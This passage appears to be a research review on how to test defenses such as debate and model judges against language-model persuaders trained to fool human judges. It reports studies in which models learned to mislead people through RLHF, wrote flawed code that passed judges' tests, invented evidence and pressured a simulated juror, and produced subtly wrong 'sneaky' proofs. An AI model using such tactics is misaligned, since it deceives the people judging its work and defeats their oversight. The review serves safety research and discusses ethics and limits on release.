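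Barnes and Christiano did not expect the number example to fool judges, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying and saw no obvious way to distinguish them from honest ones.

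Honest physics arguments were long, too. The team wrote out less than half of two such arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. At the final steps, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was practically certain or only 96% likely. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who does not know the subject.

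A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. That would work if the debater could explain the suspicion. But experts may distrust an argument because they have seen many like it, and Barnes and Christiano doubted that a debate could convey such an intuition to a layperson. The discussion also revealed that nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

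### Putting probabilities on the steps

Under the older rules, the honest debater had to choose a faulty step to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. One debater, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and the process repeats until the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses if it did not.

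Suppose an argument makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Under the old rules, the honest debater would attack a true claim nine times out of ten and lose. Under the new rules, the estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and calls its probability too low, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Calling the probability too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from a flaw it cannot locate, and the estimator has already defeated the argument as a whole by saying that one claim is false.

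A dishonest estimator could treat a true argument in the same way. If all ten claims are correct and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being correct, each error is small, but together they can undermine the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

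Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose that 200 out of 300 studies do. About 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong before the majority was in doubt, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. A conclusion that required all 300 findings to be right would have a ρ of 300, and there would be no guarantee at the same 1% error rate. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested that people could trust a large argument if overturning it would take many flaws, and stability makes that idea precise.

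With this assumption, the paper proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable, using not much more computing than the prover. The bound on that computing includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of claims in each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each step has very few claims. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and corrected.

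This protection also leads the protocol to reject true answers supported only by unstable arguments, because it cannot distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider this safe, since the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one, but they add that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened with many important questions. Nobody knows how many of the physics arguments at OpenAI would have been stable. Long chains in which every step must hold are the least likely to be stable, and the team's honest arguments were partly of that kind.

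The guaranteed reward for an honest prover may also be too small for a human experiment to detect. It is at least 1/ρ raised to the power *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256 on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1, though the actual reward could be larger. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that tested the protocol.

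### Whether anyone has run the full design

The full design has human judges who have learned a defense, persuaders who learn from those judges over several rounds, and held-out judges for the final test. A single search of arXiv in October 2026, limited to papers from 2025 onward, found no experiment with all three. The search did not cover psychology journals or older work, so such an experiment may exist.

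A recent experiment comes close to this design in a different way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Six model judges read each new version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version.

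In the final test, 369 people each judged one debate. The rewriting shifted their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four biases had a significant effect on its own. The shift favored the rewritten side whether that side was right or wrong, so the result shows that style can sway the judge of a debate, but not that it helps liars more than honest debaters. These people were held-out judges because they had given no earlier feedback, but all of that feedback had come from models.

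| Experiment | Human judges | Defense | Persuaders learned from human judges | Held-out judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Debate | Yes | No |
| Barnes and Christiano | Yes | Debate, with changing rules | Yes, informally | No final test |
| Rajivan and Gonzalez | Yes | None | No | Yes |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Yes | Detail rule | No | Yes |
| Pfründer and colleagues | No | A trained classifier | No | No |
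| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | Yes | Debate | No | Yes |

Cost is probably not the obstacle for experiments with short written arguments. A study might have 80 persuaders, half of them with feedback, who each write five practice arguments. If five judges read each argument in the feedback group, the practice rounds need 1,000 judgments. If each persuader also writes four arguments for the first test and four for the final one, and 20 judges read each, the tests add 12,800 judgments. At the 15 pence per judgment that Kleinberg and colleagues paid, the judges would cost about £2,100. Paying each persuader £9 an hour for three hours of work would cost about the same. Live debates would be much slower to run because every verdict also takes two debaters' time. Michael and colleagues needed about half a year to collect 250 sessions between people.

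## Persuader models trained on judges' decisions

Human persuaders learn slowly from verdicts because they see few of them. A language model can learn from tens of thousands of verdicts and then write as many arguments as the experimenter wants, so training can give a deceiver far more opportunity to adapt to judges than any group of people could use.

### From verdicts to a trained persuader

Researchers first collect verdicts from judges who read arguments for true and false answers. They then fit a reward model to predict how likely a judge is to accept a given argument. Training a persuader can require many thousands of scores, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them all, so the researchers use the reward model's predictions to get more persuasive arguments. Finally, they test these arguments on people who gave none of the earlier verdicts.

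Best-of-N leaves the persuader unchanged. The persuader writes N arguments for the same answer, and the researchers keep the one that the reward model rates highest. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the persuader to make it more likely to write high-scoring arguments. It can then argue about new questions without the reward model. A related method trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports using a version of this method to train debaters with a model judge.

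The final test needs human judges because a persuader can earn high scores with arguments that no person would accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a summarizing model that learned to get high scores from an automatic scorer with summaries that any reader would have noticed were barely readable. A persuader trained to deceive a reward model threatens human judges only if people share the weaknesses it learned to exploit.

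### How much selection can achieve

Suppose each argument independently has a 20% chance of being convincing, and the scorer always recognizes a convincing one. The chance that all ten arguments in a batch fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the best of ten is convincing about 89% of the time.

Real scorers make mistakes. Suppose a scorer only sorts arguments into promising and unpromising ones, and the experimenter picks a promising one at random, or any argument if none looks promising. The table shows how often the chosen argument is convincing.

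| Scorer | One argument | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Right about 90% of arguments of each kind | 20% | 66% | 69% |
| Right about 70% of arguments of each kind | 20% | 37% | 37% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, the scorer rates an average of 38 arguments in a batch of 100 as promising, of which 14 are convincing and 24 are not. The experimenter therefore picks a convincing one 14 times out of 38, and a larger batch does not improve those odds. If a paper reports only N, readers can learn little about how strong the attack was.

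Arguments on the same question also tend to succeed or fail together. If every argument works on a fifth of the questions and none works on the rest, the best of ten arguments still works only 20% of the time.

Best-of-N had a modest effect in its largest test on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked about a political issue with a language model. The researchers fitted a reward model to 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. In later conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most.

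This selection increased the change in opinion by an average of 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for two Llama models, one small and one large. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained heavily gained only 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more uniform replies, which left the reward model less to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points, perhaps because successful examples alone don't show which parts of a conversation changed people's opinions.

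Selection can also make a persuader less accurate after very few samples. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a low-compute trial run for reinforcement learning on 28 questions, which included programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles. A language model wrote 50 solutions to each question, and a weaker model, acting as the judge, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. On the ten programming problems, selecting solutions by this estimate made them more likely to win the judge's approval but less likely to be correct. In some settings, ten samples were enough to produce this effect. On the grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimizing against a weak judge is not always harmful. The outcome depends on whether most of the solutions the judge rates highest are correct.

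The group could use one pool of solutions for every value of N instead of drawing a new batch each time. If a judge ranks 50 solutions from worst to best, and N random draws are made with replacement, the solution with rank *r* is the best one drawn with probability (*r*/50)ᴺ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ᴺ. The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above it, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected. Someone testing a human-side defense could use the same formula to plot false acceptance against N if people had judged every argument in the pool. At 15 pence per judgment, 20 judges for each of 50 arguments would cost £150 per question.

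A defense that withstands best-of-N may still fail against reinforcement learning, which can find a trick that works on many questions and train the persuader to use it regularly, whereas best-of-N starts afresh on each question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such tricks.

### Training on approval without asking for deception

Models can become more misleading even when nobody asks them to deceive. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making language models more useful. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model predicted the verdicts Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debate, and another predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models.

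In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, instead of using human verdicts. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people checked programs mainly by running a few simple tests. The reward agreed with people's verdicts (correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as people agreed with each other (0.63).

The researchers then had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For programming, they recruited ten students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often these judges accepted a wrong output.

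| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the first and last increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. Relative to their starting values, both rates rose by about 60%. The models barely improved at the tasks themselves.

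Several controls make it unlikely that these increases are artifacts of the comparison. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model could not look more misleading just by failing on different questions. Judges didn't know which version had produced an output, and no judge saw the same question twice. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained model. Judges also put in at least as much effort with the trained model, as the programmers spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

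Training may also have made some correct answers less believable. After the reading model was trained on verdicts, judges' approval of its answers rose by 6.0 points and their error rate rose by 15.6 points. Accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) raises both figures, while rejecting a correct one (a false rejection) raises the error rate but lowers approval. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, false acceptances account for about 11 points of the additional errors and false rejections for about 5. The same calculation for the other two runs gives almost no change in false rejections.

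The reading result might not hold for people who have time to read the passage. The judges had three minutes, far too little to read carefully through passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and they were wrong 43% of the time even before the model learned from verdicts. The model may also have seen too little of the passage, since it was a small version of Llama 2, which normally takes in at most 4,096 tokens. If it couldn't see the evidence, learning to give convincing answers would have been easier than learning to give correct ones.

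The programming result is more relevant for testing defenses. Judges can catch errors by running a program on a few tests, and the reward imitated this check. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The wrong programs were also harder to read, which made judges rely more on testing. Testing had caught many bad programs before, but it worked much less well against a model trained on an imitation of it. Because no group judged the programs without running them, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit of testing disappeared.

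Later research makes the direction of the effect found in 2024 more credible. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which models became more deceptive when researchers optimized them for human feedback, and one from 2026 in which such behavior sometimes spread to unrelated tasks. The size of the increases in false acceptance is less certain, because they were measured with 45 judges and two small models that are now old.

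### Why trained persuaders invent evidence

In the political conversations, when the reward model selected the Llama models' replies, the share of claims that an automated fact-checker rated accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points, and the number of claims rose by about one per conversation. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They found some evidence that whatever made the models persuasive, including packing in more information, also made them less accurate.

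A persuader can usually find true facts to support a reasonable policy, but it may have to invent some if the evidence is limited. Wei and colleagues studied this using 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence for each case. It sent three messages to a juror, also played by a language model, which reported its probability of convicting after each one. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward depended only on how much that probability rose.

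Two models became much more persuasive after this training. Before it, they raised the probability of conviction by 49 and 37 points with a juror who began at 10%. Afterwards, both raised it by 86 points. Their use of three strategies grew most: giving false information, misrepresenting the real evidence, and pressing the juror to change its mind without offering a reason. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when trying to persuade someone to view a house or change their diet, tasks they had not been trained on.

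One of the models gave false information in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the juror who started at 10%. A warning that makes judges more suspicious might therefore lead a trained deceiver to invent more. That could help judges who can check claims and hurt those who can't.

Wei and colleagues considered two reasons for the growth in invented evidence, the first of which was the reward. They compared strategies across 8,800 conversations, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the strategies most closely associated with a higher final belief. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward did not favor it over the others.

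The second reason was that the models became worse at recognizing their own inventions. When asked whether an invented claim was accurate, more heavily trained versions wrongly said yes more often. This mistake was more common when the question came in the middle of the prosecution than when it came on its own. Some inventions may therefore have been errors that the reward encouraged rather than deliberate lies. But such errors can't be the main explanation for the trained models' behavior as a whole, because after extra training made the models almost perfect at recognizing invented claims, they still used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before.

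Instructions about which strategies were acceptable helped a little at first, and practice on clean examples helped more, but both effects weakened as the models continued to learn from the juror's belief. Sometimes a model identified a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning but used it in its message anyway. Deducting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better. The models then used less than half as many forbidden strategies, and adding clean examples from a stronger model brought the total reduction to 72% for one model and 61% for the other. The penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion of the facts.

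The penalties also made the models less persuasive. With penalties, training increased the models' effect on the juror by between 26% and 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% when only belief counted. Someone who wants an honest persuader may accept this loss. An experimenter testing a defense should be more careful, because a real deceiver would not accept penalties for lying, and a defense that holds against a penalized persuader may fail against a stronger one.

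These results come entirely from models. The same model played the juror, identified the forbidden strategies and set the penalties, so a prosecutor could have reduced its penalties partly by phrasing the same tactics in ways the model missed. People may also respond differently to some of the tactics. A line such as "I urge you to update your belief" might move a model that has to report a number, but would probably strike a human juror as odd.

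Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, likewise trained a small persuader against another model, and its gains carried over to other receiver models. The 45 people in their study read transcripts and rated whether the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable, but the trained persuader never tried to persuade them.

### Training against the defense itself

A trained persuader tests a defense only if it was trained on decisions by judges who were using that defense. A persuader trained on unaided judges' verdicts can learn what persuades people in general, but not, for example, which details satisfy a checklist or which objections an opposing arguer tends to miss.

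The experimenter should therefore collect verdicts from two similar groups of judges, one with the defense and one without, and train a persuader on each. Both persuaders should start from the same model and get the same number of verdicts and the same amount of training. These invented rates of false acceptance show what the comparison can reveal:

| Deceiver | Judges without the rule | Judges with the rule |
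|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 20% |
| Trained on judges without the rule | 56% | 32% |
| Trained on judges with the rule | 50% | 44% |

Training on unaided judges makes the deceiver better at fooling judges both with and without the rule, but the rule still prevents 24 points of false acceptance. Against the deceiver trained on judges with the rule, it prevents only 6 points. Testing only the first deceiver would therefore make the rule seem to hold up well against training. Among judges with the rule, false acceptance rises from 20% to 44%, but about half of that rise also occurs when the deceiver is trained on unaided judges.

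The comparison is fair only if the two reward models predict verdicts about equally well. Judges with a defense may be harder to predict, especially if the defense makes them ask questions or listen to an opponent. The deceiver trained against them would then learn from a noisier score and look weak because of its training. Experimenters should set aside some verdicts from each group, test both reward models on them, and collect more verdicts if one model does much worse. In a debate, the reward model also has to see the opponent's replies, since the judge decides after hearing both sides.

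The experimenter also needs to collect new verdicts during training. As the persuader changes, it writes arguments unlike those that the judges first read, and the reward model's predictions become less reliable. If the experimenter never updates the reward model with new verdicts, the persuader may spend most of its training exploiting errors that human judges don't make. The defense would then pass the final test without having faced a strong attack.

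Experimenters should assign the persuader the true answer on half of the training questions, since honest persuaders need the same preparation as deceivers. Wen and colleagues trained models that chose their own answers. This suits a study of unintended deception but does not guarantee a determined deceiver on every test question.

The cost is manageable for short written arguments. If each reward model needed one verdict for every conversation used for the political study's reward model, verdicts for two groups would cost about £17,000 at 15 pence each. Verdicts on live conversations would cost much more, because conversations in the political study lasted nine minutes on average.

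The experiments by Arcadia Alignment used a similar structure with model judges. The group selected solutions for a judge that saw only the solution, then for one that also read a critic's objections. On the programming problems, selection for the unaided judge lowered accuracy, and adding the critic removed this effect. On the formal proofs, however, letting the solver answer the critic lowered accuracy and raised the solver's chance of winning. Selecting the most effective critiques gave little benefit over an ordinary critic, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

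The group did not report how the solutions selected for the unaided judge did when the judge also heard the critic. That result would provide the static test, and the scores needed to calculate it should already exist. The solver was trying to answer correctly, so the experiments show how a critic changes which solutions get selected, but not how well it would stop a deceiver assigned to a wrong answer.

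### Debriefing the judges

People who accept a false answer in an experiment may go on believing it. In the political study, participants received a debrief after the conversation, yet 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The study did not compare people with and without a debrief, and the issues had no correct answer to reveal, so the result does not show that debriefing fails. But experimenters have good reason not to assume that the effects of persuasion will fade quickly.

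Experimenters who know the right answers can tell each judge which answers were true and explain what was wrong with the arguments for the false ones. A general notice that some information was inaccurate is not enough when a persuader makes many claims. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. A participant given only a general notice would not know which six or seven claims were false. They may also reject the true claims, so the debrief should confirm those too.

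Experimenters usually have to withhold the correct answers until a judge has finished, because people who learn them after each question become more suspicious of a deceptive model. Experimenters can then easily fail to debrief people who leave early. In the political study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned a condition but before giving their final opinion. An experimenter can send such people the debrief separately. It also helps to ask everyone afterwards which answer they now believe, so that anyone who still accepts a false one can get a fuller explanation.

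Researchers can limit the possible harm by asking about subjects such as science fiction stories, where a false belief matters little, rather than medicines, where it could lead someone to make a dangerous decision. Judges should also know before they agree to take part that some arguments will be false and that their verdicts may train a more persuasive model. Someone might be willing to be fooled once for research but unwilling to help build a system that fools others.

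### Keeping trained persuaders out of circulation

A persuader trained against a defense can be used to attack anyone who relies on that defense. The reward model needs protection too, because somebody could combine it with a different persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on conversations with GPT-4o, and it also made the small Llama model about 50% more persuasive. The judges' verdicts are also sensitive, since anyone who has them can train a new reward model. Withholding the trained persuader would therefore offer little protection if the data were published.

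Researchers in this field have generally favored openness. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and replication materials. Wen and colleagues also released their code, as did Wei and colleagues, who argue that their findings can help others design safer systems. Openness lets other researchers check for mistakes. It is easy to justify for a model that has learned to influence a simulated juror in centuries-old trials, but harder to justify for one that has learned how a bank's staff check payment requests or how reviewers at an AI company decide whether to trust a model's work.

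Experimenters who train such a persuader could publish the design, the error rates and a general description of the weaknesses, but withhold the persuader, the reward model, the verdicts and the most successful false arguments. Other teams could still check the results by running the persuader on the original team's computers with new judges or a revised defense, with a record of every use. People who already rely on the defense should hear about its weaknesses before publication, so they have time to change it. If the experimenters plan no further tests, they can delete the persuader, since they could rebuild it from the verdicts and code.

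## Whether model judges can replace people in the search for weaknesses

A reward model still has to learn from human verdicts. Researchers can avoid collecting them by using a model judge, a language model that reads the arguments and decides in a person's place, like the simulated juror in the Old Bailey trials. They use model judges because a search for persuasive arguments needs more verdicts than people can supply. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 20 AI debaters in a tournament of about 23,000 debates. Its human judges averaged at least nine minutes per verdict, so people would have needed some 3,600 hours to judge the tournament once. They would also have had to rate the arguments that debaters chose between. Some debaters used best-of-N selection, picking the highest-rated of 16 versions of each argument,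 so a three-round debate between two of them required 96 ratings before any judge saw it.

Model judges can mislead an experimenter in two ways. A persuader may learn to exploit a quirk that people don't share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, and the defense will then look weaker than it is. Or people may have a weakness that the model judge lacks. The search won't reward the persuader for finding it, so the defense will look stronger than it is. The first error shows up when the attack is tried on people and fails. The second is harder to notice because the search never finds the attack that would work on people, so nobody tests it.

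### What persuades people and what persuades models

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found examples of both kinds of difference. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and formally acknowledge replies that change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight language models then played the poster and decided on each reply separately. Depending on the model, 41% to 46% of these decisions differed from the poster's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

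Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. People were also more receptive to confident wording, which had no detectable effect on the models. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. A search that used these models as judges would therefore miss the benefit of confident wording and push persuaders toward repeating the poster's vocabulary, which works less well on people. However, these effects were small, and the forum's posters were not using a defense.

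The models scored poorly at predicting what changed one stranger's mind, but another person might not have done much better, because people often disagree about which argument is more persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared pairs of legal arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 of 180 pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on 56% of pairs, while a model judge agreed with the human majority on 72%.

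Averages over many judgments can be more reliable than single ones. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports that people's ranking of 22 persuaders was very stable, although their individual judgments hardly agreed. The two law graduates and the model judges also all ranked the same AI advocate first. For an experimenter looking for strong deceivers, it therefore matters more that model judges rank persuaders as people do than that they agree with people on each argument.

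### Debaters chosen by models and judged by people

Khan and colleagues ran the main early test of whether findings from model judges also hold for human judges. Their debaters argued about the same kind of science fiction story that Michael and colleagues had used with human debaters, and as in that study, the judges could not read the story. The debaters were four language models, which the researchers strengthened by best-of-N selection or by having another model criticize their drafts.

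Before the main experiment, the researchers spent five weeks on seven pilots, in which people gave 2,362 verdicts. They used the pilots to try out debaters that had done well with model judges and to adjust the instructions and argument length. In the main experiment, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judges | Accuracy without help | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
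| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Model judges and people both did best with debate and worst without help. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help for both, though people's unaided score came from a separate set of questions. Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the model judge but only 10 points with people. A study that used only the model judge would therefore have ranked the formats correctly but overstated debate's advantage over consultancy, reporting more than twice the advantage found with people.

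The tournament rated debaters on the Elo scale from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. Model judges became more accurate as debaters' ratings rose, because added skill helped debaters more when they were arguing for the true answer. The judges became less accurate as consultants grew stronger.

Khan and colleagues tested whether debaters' ratings mattered to people by having them judge two weaker debaters on 32 new questions. The debater in the main experiment was rated 141, and the weaker two were rated 79 and −60. People were less accurate when they judged debates between the weaker models, so the main finding held. But their results with the two weaker models were very similar, even though the 139-point gap between those models predicts that the higher-rated one would win 69% of debates. The gap between the top two debaters was only 62 points.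 Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people would rank debaters differently, though three debaters are too few to show how differently.

The researchers also found that the model judges preferred longer arguments and changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. Model judges also gave weight to quotations that the software had not verified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. They were overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident. The researchers limited argument length and had the models judge each debate in both orders, but such measures only work against biases that somebody has noticed. The preference for length may not be peculiar to models, since people on ChangeMyView shared it.

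Selecting arguments with a model may also have weakened the honest side. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. The scoring model did not have access to the story, so its scores could not reflect whether a better quotation existed. If a defense includes an honest arguer, some of the defense's failures may come from poorly chosen honest arguments.

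The main experiment is a less strict test than it may seem, because its human judges had also taken part in the pilots. They had not seen the final questions, but their earlier verdicts had influenced the setup, so they were not held-out judges. The researchers also did not train any deceiver on human verdicts. The results therefore show that debate worked against arguments chosen by a model, but not how well it would work against a persuader that had learned what fools people.

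### A deceiver and a model judge trained in turn

Khan and colleagues improved the persuaders without changing the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained both the persuader and the judge. They based the training on a game in which the judge moves first and the persuader then responds as well as it can, the same order as in most adaptive tests.

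A language model wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model, called the verifier, judged them. In some runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the solver's compute. The solver earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the solver against it.

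In early rounds, sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes or steps that did not follow. Later judges had learned from such solutions, so the deceiver needed more training to fool them, and the flaws in its solutions became subtler. A typical late solution had only one flaw, such as turning the words of the problem into the wrong equation. Retraining the judge thus removed many of the tricks that a person would have caught immediately.

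Kirchner and colleagues also measured how much adaptation a defense can withstand by training new deceivers against the finished judges and counting the training steps each needed to succeed. After the first round, no deceiver fooled judges that had a hundredth of the solver's compute within 8,000 steps, while judges that had a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The same test would be impractical with people.

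Kirchner and colleagues showed solutions from each round of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. As training went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate with helpful solutions but less accurate with sneaky ones. The drop in accuracy suggests that a deceiver trained against a model can also become better at deceiving people, but the researchers describe the test of sneaky solutions as a pilot with design flaws, and people still judged a comparatively high share of them correctly. The time limit may also have mattered, since a subtle arithmetic mistake is easier to miss in 45 seconds than in five minutes.

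The choice of model judge also affected the outcome. A judge with as much compute as the solver did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and training became unstable when the judge had only a ten-thousandth as much. Poor training settings might explain both failures, but an experimenter can't assume that any low-compute model will work as a judge.

### Simulated people

A model judge can also simulate a person whose opinion changes during a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulators with people. Participants discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with the language model GPT-5, and rated their agreement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. About half barely changed their minds. The others changed their ratings a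 lot early on and then moved partly back.

The researchers built three simulators. The first was a language model with ordinary instructions to play a person. The second also had a description of how the claim related to other beliefs. The third, a structured simulator, kept a probability for each of these beliefs and updated each probability by a fixed rule after every message. It used a language model only to interpret the messages and write replies.

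Another language model rated each conversation from 0 to 100 for how human it looked. The structured simulator scored 81, real people 80, and the other two simulators about 65 and 64. But people should have done the rating, because a model may fail to detect the same unnatural behavior that makes a simulator a poor substitute for a person.

A second test compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the structured simulator and 0.145 for each of the others. When the researchers used one person's beliefs to predict another's, the error was 0.151. A simulator that always responds close to the average can predict a stranger better than another person can, because that person has peculiarities of their own, so the simulators' small lead does not show that they are realistic. The test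 used only one claim, and the researchers call it a pilot.

The clearest failure came when a persuader gave no arguments and only repeated that the claim was true or false. The two simpler simulators moved more after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In a conversation about internet censorship, the simulator with ordinary instructions moved by 89 percentage points after repetition and by less than one point after GPT-5's arguments. The structured simulator moved more after arguments than after repetition.

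This changed the ranking of persuaders. When the researchers compared the repeating persuader with five leading language models, it came second on the simplest simulator, first on the one that added a description of related beliefs, and last on the structured one. A persuader trained against either of the simpler simulators could therefore learn to repeat itself instead of arguing. People would probably resist repetition better than those simulators did, but the study did not test this, because GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations. It therefore can't show which simulator's ranking of the six persuaders is closest to how people would rank them.

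Simulated people can also react too strongly to ordinary arguments. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compared simulated and real participants after conversations about environmental behavior, and the simulated participants changed more. An experimenter who relied on simulated participants would overestimate the persuader's effect, even if they changed in the same direction as real people.

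Using several simulators might keep a persuader from specializing in the quirks of one. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, simulated people with different biases, such as clinging to a first opinion or giving new evidence too much weight. Small persuaders trained on a mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on rational decision-makers. The final test used another language model, though, so the gain may not carry over to people.

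### A persuader that fails on a program and succeeds on people

Simulators can also understate the danger. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a persuader that almost never persuaded a scripted target but often persuaded people. They tested whether persuaders work out what another person knows and wants. In their game, a target chose among three policy proposals but knew only some of their effects. The persuader knew all the effects and had to choose which to reveal to get the target to pick a particular proposal. In the harder version, the persuader had to find out what the target already knew and valued.

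The scripted target was a program that chose the best proposal according to assigned preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions but never volunteered information. In two further experiments, people replaced it, first with assigned preferences and then with their own. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded in the harder version. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI model.

| Target | o3 | Human persuaders |
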